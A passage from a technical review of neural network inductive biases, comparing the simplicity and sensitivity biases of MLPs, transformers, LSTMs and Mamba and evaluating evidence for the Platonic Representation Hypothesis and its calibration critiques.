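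A ReLU network could fit the training data perfectly for M = 10, 7 and 4, but it got new examples right only for M = 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions of the task once the researchers tuned a constant that multiplies the input to each unit. For networks with Gaussian activations, the best constant was larger for the higher-frequency versions, as we would expect if the complexity a network is biased toward has to match that of the task.

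However, some activation functions failed at every setting, so matching the complexity is not enough. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, found a difference between families that a complexity score would not capture. They trained networks to separate two classes of points that formed concentric circles on a plane in a high-dimensional space, where the other dimensions contained only noise. MLPs learned the task whatever the plane's orientation, but ResNet18, a much larger convolutional network, seldom generalised when the orientation was random. Rotating the plane doesn't make the boundary more complex, so the ResNet's bias must concern directions in the input as well as complexity.

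### Transformers with random weights

Teney and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it random weights and one starting token, then had it generate 100 tokens by always choosing the most probable next one. For each variant of the model, they averaged the Lempel-Ziv complexity of 1,000 such sequences, each generated with new random weights.

The standard model produced fairly compressible sequences. Replacing its GELU units with ReLUs made the sequences more compressible, while using tanh or sine made them less so. Making activations larger by changing the scale in layer normalisation affected complexity much as it had in MLPs. Extra depth widened the differences between activation functions.

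The researchers infer that transformers inherit their bias from the same components as MLPs. In their view, GELUs, layer normalisation and residual connections push towards simplicity, and attention pushes towards complexity. The GPT-2 results support this for activation functions and the scale of activations. But every variant had the usual attention and residual connections, so the claims about those two rest on the MLP experiments. Attention multiplies activations together, as gates do, but it also averages over tokens, which could make the output smoother. Only an experiment that varies attention would show which effect is larger.

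How strong is the bias in an untrained transformer? Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, generated sequences from untrained GPT-2 models using only two tokens. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest string that produces it by repetition, so 0101… has a complexity of 2. Among sequences of ten tokens, simple ones were much more common than complex ones. For sequences of 100 tokens, they compared the average complexity with that of coin flips:

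| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, three sizes | 46.34 to 60.81 |

The gap between untrained models and coin flips is less than 0.4, though with 100,000 sequences from each source, it is far too large to be chance. Training lowers the average by a further 37 to 52, so by this measure, nearly all of GPT-2's preference for simple sequences comes from training.

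The measure is crude and may miss much of the bias. For example, a string of fifty 0s followed by fifty 1s gets the maximum score of 100, because repeating a shorter string can't produce it. But Teney's experiment may also exaggerate the bias, because always choosing the most probable token turns a slight preference into a certainty.

### Learning a better non-linearity

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a shared preference for simplicity helps explain why the same few architectures work on so many kinds of data. They converted tabular data, including airline delay records, into images with one pixel per feature and trained a small convolutional network on them. The network generalised well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated.

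An activation function that improved on ReLU by making a network's functions more complex would be evidence that this preference doesn't suit every task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for better activation functions for MLPs. They represented each activation function as about 50 points joined by straight lines, with adjustable heights. An inner loop trained a network with the function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the heights to improve the network's results on data it had not trained on.

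For classifying images, ReLU was already close to the best they could find. A search that started from ReLU ended near GELU, which engineers had already adopted. Other tasks benefited from more complex functions:

- **Regression.** When the network had to output a digit's value as a quantity instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned functions were clearly more accurate.
- **Tables.** On 16 datasets, ordinary MLPs generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap.
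- **Modular addition.** Networks with a learned function trained about ten times faster.

The activation function also affected which features a network used. In one experiment, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either was enough to identify the class. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, so it did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A network with a different activation function relied more on the photograph, but with enough training it came to rely mainly on the digit.

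Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, extended the method to transformers. They learned replacements for the GELUs in the MLP layers and the softmax in attention, then trained new models from scratch with these replacements frozen. The gains were large on eight algorithmic tasks, such as addition and copying. For example, models learned addition two to three times faster, and results varied less between random seeds.

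Most of these gains did not transfer to other tasks, and a non-linearity learned for one task often did worse than the standard one on another. The exceptions were closely related tasks, such as addition and addition with the digits reversed. In the 2025 experiments on MLPs, by contrast, Teney and colleagues found a single activation function that raised average accuracy across 22 algorithmic tasks from 19.9% to 61.5%. Those tasks all combined two numbers with a single operation, so they were probably more alike than tasks such as copying a sequence and checking whether parentheses balance.

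For language and computer code, the gains were small but mostly carried over from one dataset to another. The largest models, with 12 layers, learned from web text and had these prediction errors (lower is better):

| Non-linearity in the MLP layers | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.89 |
| GELU or ReLU | 3.72 |
| Learned | 3.68 |

The standard functions thus already provide about four-fifths of the improvement that the learned one gives over having none.

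Nearly all the gains on both kinds of task came from the MLP layers. This is only weak evidence that attention matters less, because the researchers found attention's non-linearity much harder to optimise. When the search started from the softmax, it barely moved away from it.

Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers settled on ReLU-like units by trial and error, largely on image tasks. If so, convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba seem to prefer similar functions partly because engineers reused components that worked, and a new design without those components might not share the bias.

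### State-space models

No study seems to have drawn random weights for Mamba, or any other state-space model, and scored the resulting functions in this way. The closest work, *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models* (Yu, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), concerns a different kind of frequency. They trained S4D, an earlier state-space model, to estimate the strengths of three waves mixed in one signal. The model estimated the slowest wave much better than the fastest.

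Researchers traced the low-frequency bias of state space models to the matrix A in the state update. The imaginary parts of its complex entries determine which frequencies the state responds to. These usually start low, and training hardly changes them. On one image task, they moved by an average of 1.43%. The researchers could weaken or even reverse the bias by choosing different starting values or changing how strongly training responds to high frequencies.

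This bias concerns how fast the input changes over time, whereas Teney's score measures how often the output changes as we vary the input. The function y = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ responds most strongly to a signal that alternates at every step, the highest frequency such a signal can have. Yet the function is linear, and so about as simple as a function can be. A state-space model could therefore favour slow signals without favouring simple functions, or the reverse.

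For Mamba, we can only infer the bias from its components. Its residual connections, normalisation and Swish units should favour simple functions. Its gates should favour complex ones, as should its state update, which multiplies input-dependent quantities at every token. In MLPs, residual connections brought complexity close to its lowest level with every activation function, so Mamba probably has a simplicity bias too.

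By the same reasoning, LSTMs should have a weaker bias, because they have gates and tanh units and often lack residual connections between layers. This prediction is uncertain because an LSTM's memory cell adds new values to old ones at each step, much as a residual connection does between layers.

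## How trained transformers, recurrent networks and MLPs differ in their preference for simple functions

If gates and tanh units weaken simplicity bias, LSTMs should compute more complex functions than transformers. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared the two before and after training and found such a difference. They mainly measured complexity by sensitivity, the chance that flipping one random input bit changes a function's output.

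### Sensitivity and the case of parity

With three input bits, there are 8 inputs and 3 possible flips of each, or 24 flips. A function that copies the first bit changes its output only when that bit flips, which is 8 of the 24 cases, so its sensitivity is 1/3. Majority outputs whichever value is more common. No single flip changes its output at 000 or 111, but two of the three flips do at each of the other six inputs, so its sensitivity is 12/24, or 1/2. Parity changes with every flip, so its sensitivity is 1, the maximum.

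If coin flips decide a function's outputs, neighbouring inputs give different outputs about half the time, so a typical function scores about 1/2. Three-bit majority also scores 1/2, so by this measure it is no simpler than average. The scores differ more when the functions take more bits. On 41 bits, copying one bit scores 1/41, majority scores about 1/8, and parity still scores 1.

Parity has a short rule (start at 0 and switch at every 1), so it is among the simplest functions of 41 bits by description length, but no function is more complex by sensitivity. The claim that networks prefer simple functions therefore implies that they should favor parity under the first measure and disfavor it under the second.

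Sensitivity is closer to the Fourier score that Teney's group used. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product, and every Boolean function is a weighted sum of such products. Majority of three bits, for example, is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃

The products act as waves, and the number of bits in a product acts as its frequency. To calculate the sensitivity, we square each product's weight, multiply by its number of bits and add the results, which gives 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 3/2. Dividing by the three input bits gives 1/2, the same sensitivity as before. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, therefore treat a bias towards low sensitivity on sequences as the counterpart of the bias towards low frequencies in other networks.

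### Transformers and LSTMs on Boolean functions

Bhattamishra's group first tested networks with random weights, mostly on 20-bit inputs. When each weight was drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers' functions clustered at very low sensitivity, while the LSTMs' functions scored much higher. Even 12-layer transformers were more biased towards low sensitivity than one-layer recurrent networks. But the LSTMs' functions also scored below 1/2, the sensitivity of a typical function, so LSTMs are biased in the same direction.

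Weights that large are unusual. Under Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme that gives wider layers smaller weights, both families had low sensitivity and the gap between them narrowed, although transformers were still less sensitive. As with Mingard's tanh networks, the size of the difference depends on the distribution the weights are drawn from.

The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 randomly labeled 40-bit strings until the networks made no errors on them. Random labels carry no information about the labels of other strings, so a network's outputs on other strings reflect its own bias. The transformers consistently learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

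In the tasks with a right answer, networks trained on 30,000 labelled 40-bit strings had to classify new ones. Each of the two families succeeded on tasks that the other failed.

| Task | Sensitivity | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | 1 | failed | generalised well |
| Parity of 4 of the 40 bits | 0.1 | generalised well | fitted the training data, near chance on new strings |

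With only 20 bits, both families learned both tasks. Transformers also learned the four-bit parity when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong.

Bhattamishra and colleagues do not attribute the result in the second row to the transformers' bias towards low sensitivity, because they could not say how the transformers found the four relevant bits or why the LSTMs overfitted. They also report two results that don't fit the pattern. On a version of the sparse tasks with strings of varying length, transformers and LSTMs performed about equally well. After training on film reviews, the transformers were no less sensitive to changed words than the LSTMs.

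### Images and text

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, extended the idea to real data by randomly perturbing one token at a time. They found that transformers were less sensitive than MLPs, convolutional networks and LSTMs on both vision and language tasks. The language result conflicts with the one on film reviews, so whether transformers or LSTMs are less sensitive on text may depend on the task or on how researchers perturb the words.

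Comparisons of simplicity bias can depend heavily on how it is scored, as a study on photographs shows. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to descriptions. Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet to encode images, and others use a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. The researchers blended either the coarse or the fine detail of one photograph into another and measured how much the output changed. Their score is the sensitivity to coarse detail divided by the sensitivity to fine detail. An older score measures how smoothly the output changes as one whole photograph turns into another. On both scores, a higher value means a stronger simplicity bias.

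| Image encoder | Coarse-to-fine ratio | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.59 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 3.18 | 0.32 |

The transformer ranks first on both smoothness and the ratio, but its smoothness is almost the same as ResNet-50's. The ratio differs by a factor of 2.8 between the two ResNets, compared with a factor of 2 between the transformer and ResNet-50. With this much variation within one family, three encoders are too few to show a difference between families.

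### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

Researchers have set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computes parity, but training rarely finds such weights when inputs are long. Hahn and Rofin begin their explanation with how attention combines positions.

When attention spreads its weight widely over n positions, one bit contributes only about 1/n to the output. But to compute parity, flipping that bit must reverse the answer. In a transformer, only layer normalisation, which divides activations by their spread, can magnify such a small difference enough. Suppose n = 100 and one bit shifts the activations by 0.01. If their spread is also about 0.01, dividing by it turns the shift into a difference of about 1. But a small change in the weights could raise the spread to 0.1, which would shrink the difference to 0.1.

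Hahn and Rofin proved that this trade-off is unavoidable:

C · E[B²] ≥ S · √(n / log n) − H/n

Here S is the function's sensitivity, n is the input length and H is the number of attention heads. B is the total magnification from layer normalisation, averaged over inputs, and C grows with the size of the weights. For parity, S = 1, so the right-hand side grows with n and the network needs larger weights or more magnification for longer inputs. For majority, S falls roughly as 1/√n and the right-hand side doesn't grow. For copying one bit, S = 1/n and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero.

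Their second theorem shows that this magnification makes a network's output unstable under small changes to its weights. It measures the instability by sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a tiny random change to the weights. For a network that outputs +1 or −1, sharpness on very long inputs is at least S, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity this lower bound is close to 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. So on long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights makes a transformer that computes parity do little or no better, on average, than one that ignores its input. Such transformers are isolated points in the space of weights, and gradient descent is unlikely to reach one.

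To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with string length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for majority, copying the first bit and computing the mean. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the error fell to zero. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that lower sensitivity is associated with flatter minima, where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss.

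The difficulty disappears if the transformer outputs its intermediate results. Hahn and Rofin had it output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, so that each step depended only on the previous answer and the next bit. Sharpness then stayed low even for about 300 bits. An LSTM can do the same update in its hidden state, which probably explains why it learns full parity so easily.

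Attention's averaging over positions seems to push functions of long binary strings towards simplicity, although Teney's group expected attention to push functions towards complexity. However, Hahn and Rofin's proof covers only transformers in which every position attends to every other, whereas most language models let a token attend only to earlier ones. The proof also doesn't explain how training reaches the solutions it describes.

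Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) strengthened the result in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* by examining individual strings instead of the average. A string is insensitive if no single flip changes the output. They proved that almost every transformer has insensitive strings once inputs are long enough, and that the number of these strings grows at least as fast as a power of the input length. Parity has no insensitive strings, so randomly drawn weights have probability zero of computing it at every length.

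The same is true of copying the first bit. Its average sensitivity is very low, but flipping that bit always changes the output, so the function has no insensitive strings either. Yet transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths, as Kövér and colleagues confirm. A probability of zero in the limit of long inputs is therefore weak evidence about what transformers learn at the lengths people use. The proof also guarantees only that a tiny share of strings are insensitive, since the total number of strings grows exponentially. The random transformers the researchers sampled were far less sensitive than the theorem requires.

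### Noisy inputs

A bias towards low sensitivity should help when the training data contain errors, because sensitive functions can fit the errors too. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this by flipping some input bits in the training strings, leaving the labels unchanged, and checking whether a network would still learn the function that produced the labels.

Transformers did much better than LSTMs at learning the majority of 5 bits out of 20 or 40. At modest noise levels, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. With noise, transformers also learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs, although the two had similar success without it.

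The researchers then used random functions of five to eight bits. The transformers usually learned the wrong function, although they predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible and overfitted little. When the inputs are noisy, a simpler function can predict the label better than the true function does. Suppose the label is 1 only if two bits are both 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.3. Even when both noisy bits are 1, the chance that both true bits are 1 is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The best guess is therefore always 0, and a network that minimises its error on such data will learn a constant. Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the best predictor from noisy bits is the function itself. The transformers' early successes came from these exceptions.

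Minimising error alone would be enough to explain many of these failures. To separate its effect from that of simplicity bias, Peters and colleagues constructed a target function for which a much less sensitive function predicted the noisy labels about equally well. Transformers learned the less sensitive function, while LSTMs memorised the training data and learned neither. The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewarded sensitive functions. For a narrow range of strengths, this term led the transformers to learn the target, which is good evidence that simplicity bias had kept them from learning it.

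### Transformers and MLPs

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares a small GPT-type transformer with an MLP on a similar task. The label is the parity of about half of the d input bits. The network has to discover which bits matter, so the task gets harder as d grows.

With 8,000 training examples and 10,000 training steps, both networks reliably learned the task up to d = 16. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, the MLP reached d = 22, while the transformer got worse. The table gives the transformer's accuracy at d = 18, where guessing would score 50%. In the last two columns, the number of steps is 1.25 times the number of examples.

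| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training data | 10,000 steps: new data | Scaled steps: training data | Scaled steps: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

When trained on 80,000 examples for 10,000 steps, the transformer failed even on its training data. With 100,000 steps, it got a perfect score. The earlier failure was due to slow learning, so it is weak evidence about inductive bias.

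Training for more steps did not remove the difference between the architecture families. With 240,000 examples and 300,000 steps, the transformer reached only d = 20. The pattern reversed when Paren corrupted some of the training labels. The MLP often memorised the errors, and the transformer was more likely to learn the parity. In another test, five easy features each predicted the label 60% of the time, and one harder parity predicted it perfectly. When every batch contained new examples, the MLP did better than with a fixed set of 8,000, whereas the transformer often did worse and failed to learn the parity at larger sizes.

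These results are consistent with a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but the two networks differed in much more than architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP and a third of its learning rate. It was also trained with weight decay, which keeps weights small, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, while the MLP had neither. The transformer read the bits as a sequence of tokens, while the MLP read them as one vector. The lower learning rate, weight decay and dropout could by themselves make a network slower to learn hard features and less likely to memorise wrong labels. Paren therefore does not present the study as a head-to-head evaluation. Showing how much of the difference comes from attention would require a transformer and an MLP with matched settings.

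### Learning simple patterns first

A network can learn simple patterns first and still end up with a complex function. On functions of a few bits, Bhattamishra's LSTMs grew more sensitive gradually during training, as the transformers did, but when they overfitted, they became far more sensitive than the target function.

| Researchers | What the networks learned first | Networks |
|---|---|---|
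| Nakkiran and colleagues | a linear classifier | feed-forward networks |
| Refinetti and colleagues | averages and pairwise correlations | convolutional networks, vision transformers |
| Belrose and colleagues | simple statistics of images and text | image classifiers, language models |
| Rende and colleagues | interactions among a few tokens | transformers trained on text |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | functions with low sensitivity | transformers, LSTMs |

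In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much a network's predictions reveal about the correct label beyond what a linear classifier's predictions reveal. Early in training they added almost nothing, so the linear classifier accounted for nearly all of the network's progress. The network kept what it learned in this phase even after it fitted the training data perfectly.

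Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, reported that image classifiers first use the average value of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels, and only later use relationships among larger groups. Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found further evidence of this order in image classifiers and extended the finding to language models, where the simple statistics are the frequencies of short runs of tokens.

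Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, tested the idea on text by making copies of a dataset that keep only interactions among up to a chosen number of tokens. In a film review, "not" and "bad" each suggest a low rating, but together they suggest a decent one, so predicting the rating requires an interaction among three items: the two words and the rating. The transformers stopped improving on interactions among few tokens while still learning those among many.

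Rahaman and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks learn low-frequency functions first, a form of simplicity bias called spectral bias. The strength of this bias can vary a great deal within one family of architectures. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, studied transformers that forecast a series of measurements. These models often group neighbouring measurements into a patch, which serves as one token. Given a signal that mixed a slow and a fast wave, a model with 16 measurements per patch largely missed the fast wave, while a version with one per patch captured it much better. As with the S4D model, frequency here refers to the input signal, not the function.

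Simple-first learning has appeared in MLPs, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs, so it requires neither attention nor recurrence. Gradient descent and the structure of natural data are plausible common causes. In most datasets, simple patterns account for much of what a network can predict, and gradient descent makes the largest available improvement first. Training different architectures on data without useful simple patterns would help separate the two causes.

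### Mamba and reversed order

The closest evidence for Mamba concerns a choice between two rules. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave small Mamba models sequences containing a number followed by two symbols, each standing for an operation on that number. Suppose symbol 3 means "add 5" and symbol 4 means "add 2". For 14 of the 16 possible pairs, the correct answer came from applying both operations in turn. The researchers set a different answer for the pair 34, say "add 1", and left the pair 43 out of training to use as the test.

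A model could treat the pair 43 like the 14 regular pairs and add 7 (the composite solution), or treat it as the mirror image of 34 and add 1 (the symmetric solution). When the initial weights were small, Mamba learned the composite solution at almost every depth. Transformers can learn either solution, depending on the size of their initial weights.

Two interventions showed where this preference comes from. Mamba can pass information between tokens through its recurrent state or through an earlier short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. When Chen and colleagues blocked all information that the state carried from the number and the two symbols to later tokens, the answers barely changed. They then used sequences with other pairs of symbols and replaced the later tokens' values, just after the convolution, with values from a matching sequence that contained 43. Nearly all the answers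 changed to the one for 43. So on this task the model relies on the convolution and hardly uses its state.

A convolution gives each position its own weight, so 34 and 43 produce different mixtures, and the model cannot easily recognise one as the reverse of the other. The researchers confirmed this with a task in which the model had to match a sequence such as 1234 to its reverse. Transformers did this easily, but Mamba struggled. Mamba improved greatly when it was given a residual connection that let the tokens bypass the convolution, along with a code for each token's position. Mamba-3 and other state-space models without a short convolution may not share Mamba's preference.

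### Direction and strength

The composite solution is not clearly simpler than the symmetric one, so Mamba's bias differs in direction, which a complexity score would not show. On sensitivity, however, transformers and LSTMs seem to differ only in how strong their bias is, since random networks of both kinds score below 1/2 and transformers score lower than LSTMs.

Parity shows that this description is incomplete. Bhattamishra's group put the chance of picking parity uniformly at random from the 2³² functions of five bits at less than 1 in two billion. When they drew 10 million small LSTMs with random weights, about 1 in 30,000 computed parity, which is over 60,000 times the uniform rate. A weaker version of the transformers' bias can't explain this, because any bias against sensitive functions should make parity rarer than in a uniform draw. LSTMs seem to favour functions that a short step-by-step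 rule can compute, even very sensitive ones.

None of 10 million random transformers computed parity. A uniform sample of 10 million functions would probably have missed it too, so we can't tell from this result whether transformers avoid parity, only that they compute it far less often than LSTMs do. Knowing that two architectures both have a simplicity bias, we can expect both to favour a function that is simple by every measure, such as copying one bit. To predict whether they favour a function like parity, which is simple by only some measures, we would also need to know which measure matches each architecture's bias.

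## Whether whole representation spaces converge

If different architectures prefer similar functions, they might also learn to represent their inputs in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks are converging on a single representation of the world, whatever their architecture, and that simplicity bias is one of the reasons. Testing this requires a score for how similar two whole layers are.

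### Two ways to compare layers

Layers from two networks often have different numbers of units, and the fifth unit of one need not correspond to the fifth unit of the other. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and compare which inputs each network represents similarly.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities of all pairs of inputs. We first subtract each unit's average activation. For every pair of inputs i and j, we then take the dot product of their activations, which gives Kᵢⱼ in one network and Lᵢⱼ in the other. The score is

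CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs. If the two sets of dot products are proportional, CKA is 1. Rotating a layer's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves the score unchanged.

The other common measure, mutual nearest neighbours, depends only on which inputs are close together. For each input, we find its k nearest neighbours in each network and calculate the share that appear in both lists. The score is the average of these shares.

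The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose each layer has a single unit, so each picture gets one number, and networks P and Q respond to six pictures as follows.

| Picture | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| cat | −7 | −7 |
| dog | −5 | −5 |
| car | −1 | 5 |
| truck | 1 | 7 |
| apple | 5 | −1 |
| pear | 7 | 1 |

The cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours in both networks, as are the car and the truck, and the apple and the pear, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is 1. But P puts the vehicles in the middle, while Q puts the fruit there. The dot product for the cat and the pear is −49 in P and only −7 in Q. When each layer has one unit, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two columns, which here is (78/150)², or 0.27.

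CKA can also be high when the neighbour score is low. Suppose network R places a cat at −12, a dog at −11 and a horse at −9, and a car at 12, a truck at 11 and a bus at 9. Network S is the same, except that the dog and horse swap places, as do the truck and bus. These moves are small compared with the distance between animals and vehicles, so CKA is 0.98. But every input has a new nearest neighbour, so the neighbour score is 0.

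Huh and colleagues relied mainly on comparing nearest neighbours. They had found only a very weak trend with CKA, and they argued that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Huh and colleagues compare images and sentences to shadows of one world, and propose that networks trained on either are converging on the same statistical model of it.

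Huh and colleagues argue that as models learn more tasks, fewer representations can meet the requirements of all of them. Larger networks should also be more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is a single best one, because they can compute more functions. But a large network could also fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues expect simplicity bias to steer it away from these, and they assume that the bias gets stronger as networks grow.

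Simplicity bias is a weaker reason to expect convergence across architectures than within one, because the simplest solution for one architecture may not be the simplest for another, as with parity for transformers and LSTMs. Networks that learn the same function can still have different activations.

Huh and colleagues also suggest what the shared representation might be. With some training methods, the ideal network gives inputs a and b a dot product of

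log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every event in the world produced exactly one image and one caption, the two would have the same co-occurrence statistics, and networks trained on either would end up with the same dot products. Real captions leave things out, and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech. In line with this, the researchers found that longer, more detailed captions brought language models into closer agreement with vision models.

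*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to this last step on philosophical grounds. Similar internal structure is not enough to show that two networks represent the same reality, because both might have learned the same spurious correlations.

Huh and colleagues found evidence for convergence in 78 vision models. They compared the models' ten nearest neighbours for each of 1,000 photographs, and counted how many of 19 image classification tasks each model could solve. Models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another on the nearest neighbours.

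Of the 78 models, 17 were transformers and 61 were ResNets, one of them untrained. The pool is a poor test of whether architecture matters, because architecture, size and training data varied together. Forty-nine of the ResNets were small, each trained on a different collection of images, many of them synthetic. The transformers had mostly learned from large collections of photographs. If most of the models that solved many tasks were transformers, their shared architecture may account for some of the agreement.

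Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair of models, they reported the score for the best-matching pair of layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours for each caption matched a vision model's nearest neighbours for the corresponding image. But every model in this comparison was a transformer, so the result is not evidence about other architectures.

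The highest score between images and text was 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours matched. Random lists would score about 0.01, since each contains 10 of the 1,023 other inputs, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also acknowledge that some convergence could arise because researchers tend to favour the same kinds of model and the same hardware.

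### Why bigger models score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of units in a layer. If we shuffle the pictures for network Q, we might compare P's response to the cat with Q's response to the truck. CKA still averages 0.2 over all possible shuffles, rather than 0, so the original score of 0.27 was barely above chance.

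Two unrelated layers can resemble each other in more ways when they have more units. Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA's chance level grows roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of inputs. In the comparison of images with text, this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8. The chance level for neighbour overlap does not depend on the layers' width. It is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of inputs.

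Depth inflates scores further when researchers report only the best pair of layers. A deeper model has more layers to choose from, and, as with matching single features, the best score rises by chance alone when there are more candidates. Gröger and colleagues compared "models" made of random numbers and found that the best CKA score was higher with 128 layers than with 2.

To correct for both effects, they calibrate each score against shuffled data:

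1. Compute CKA, or another measure, for every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order for all its layers, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling a few hundred times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A perfect match still scores 1. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

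The researchers applied this to all 204 pairs of 12 language models and 17 vision transformers, and examined how closely each score followed the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one set of points can be rotated onto another) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

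The trend in nearest neighbours remained, while the trends in the global measures largely disappeared. Video models showed the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues also found that networks become more similar in which inputs they place as neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge only on which inputs are near each other.

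### When calibration hides a trend

In October 2026, *From Plato to Aristotle*, by Shi, Han and colleagues, replied that calibrating the best score can remove a real trend. CKA's chance level varies between layers because it depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension. These may not be the layers that matched best before shuffling, so calibration can compare one layer's score with another layer's chance level.

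For example, suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10. Its calibrated score is 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. A larger model has a best score of 0.55, but another of its layers raises the threshold to 0.30, so its calibrated score is 0.25/0.70, or 0.36. The larger model has a higher best score but a lower calibrated score, even if chance could explain very little of the match in the layer that scored 0.55.

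Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. In the table, 1 means that CKA with vision models always rises with the size of the language model, and −1 means that it always falls.

| Family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster, and the trend remained after calibration. When the researchers chose a middle or final layer in advance instead of searching for the best one, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. Global convergence is therefore still an open question, but the evidence for it is thin because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, and three scores in random order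 have a 1 in 6 chance of rising steadily.

Calibration hardly changed the trend in nearest-neighbour agreement, but the trend depends on how the activations are preprocessed. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activations before rescaling them. With this treatment, both CKA and neighbour agreement rose with model size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ (trends of 0.70 and 0.84). When Shi and colleagues rescaled the activations without cutting any off, both measures fell with model size (−1.00 and −0.92).

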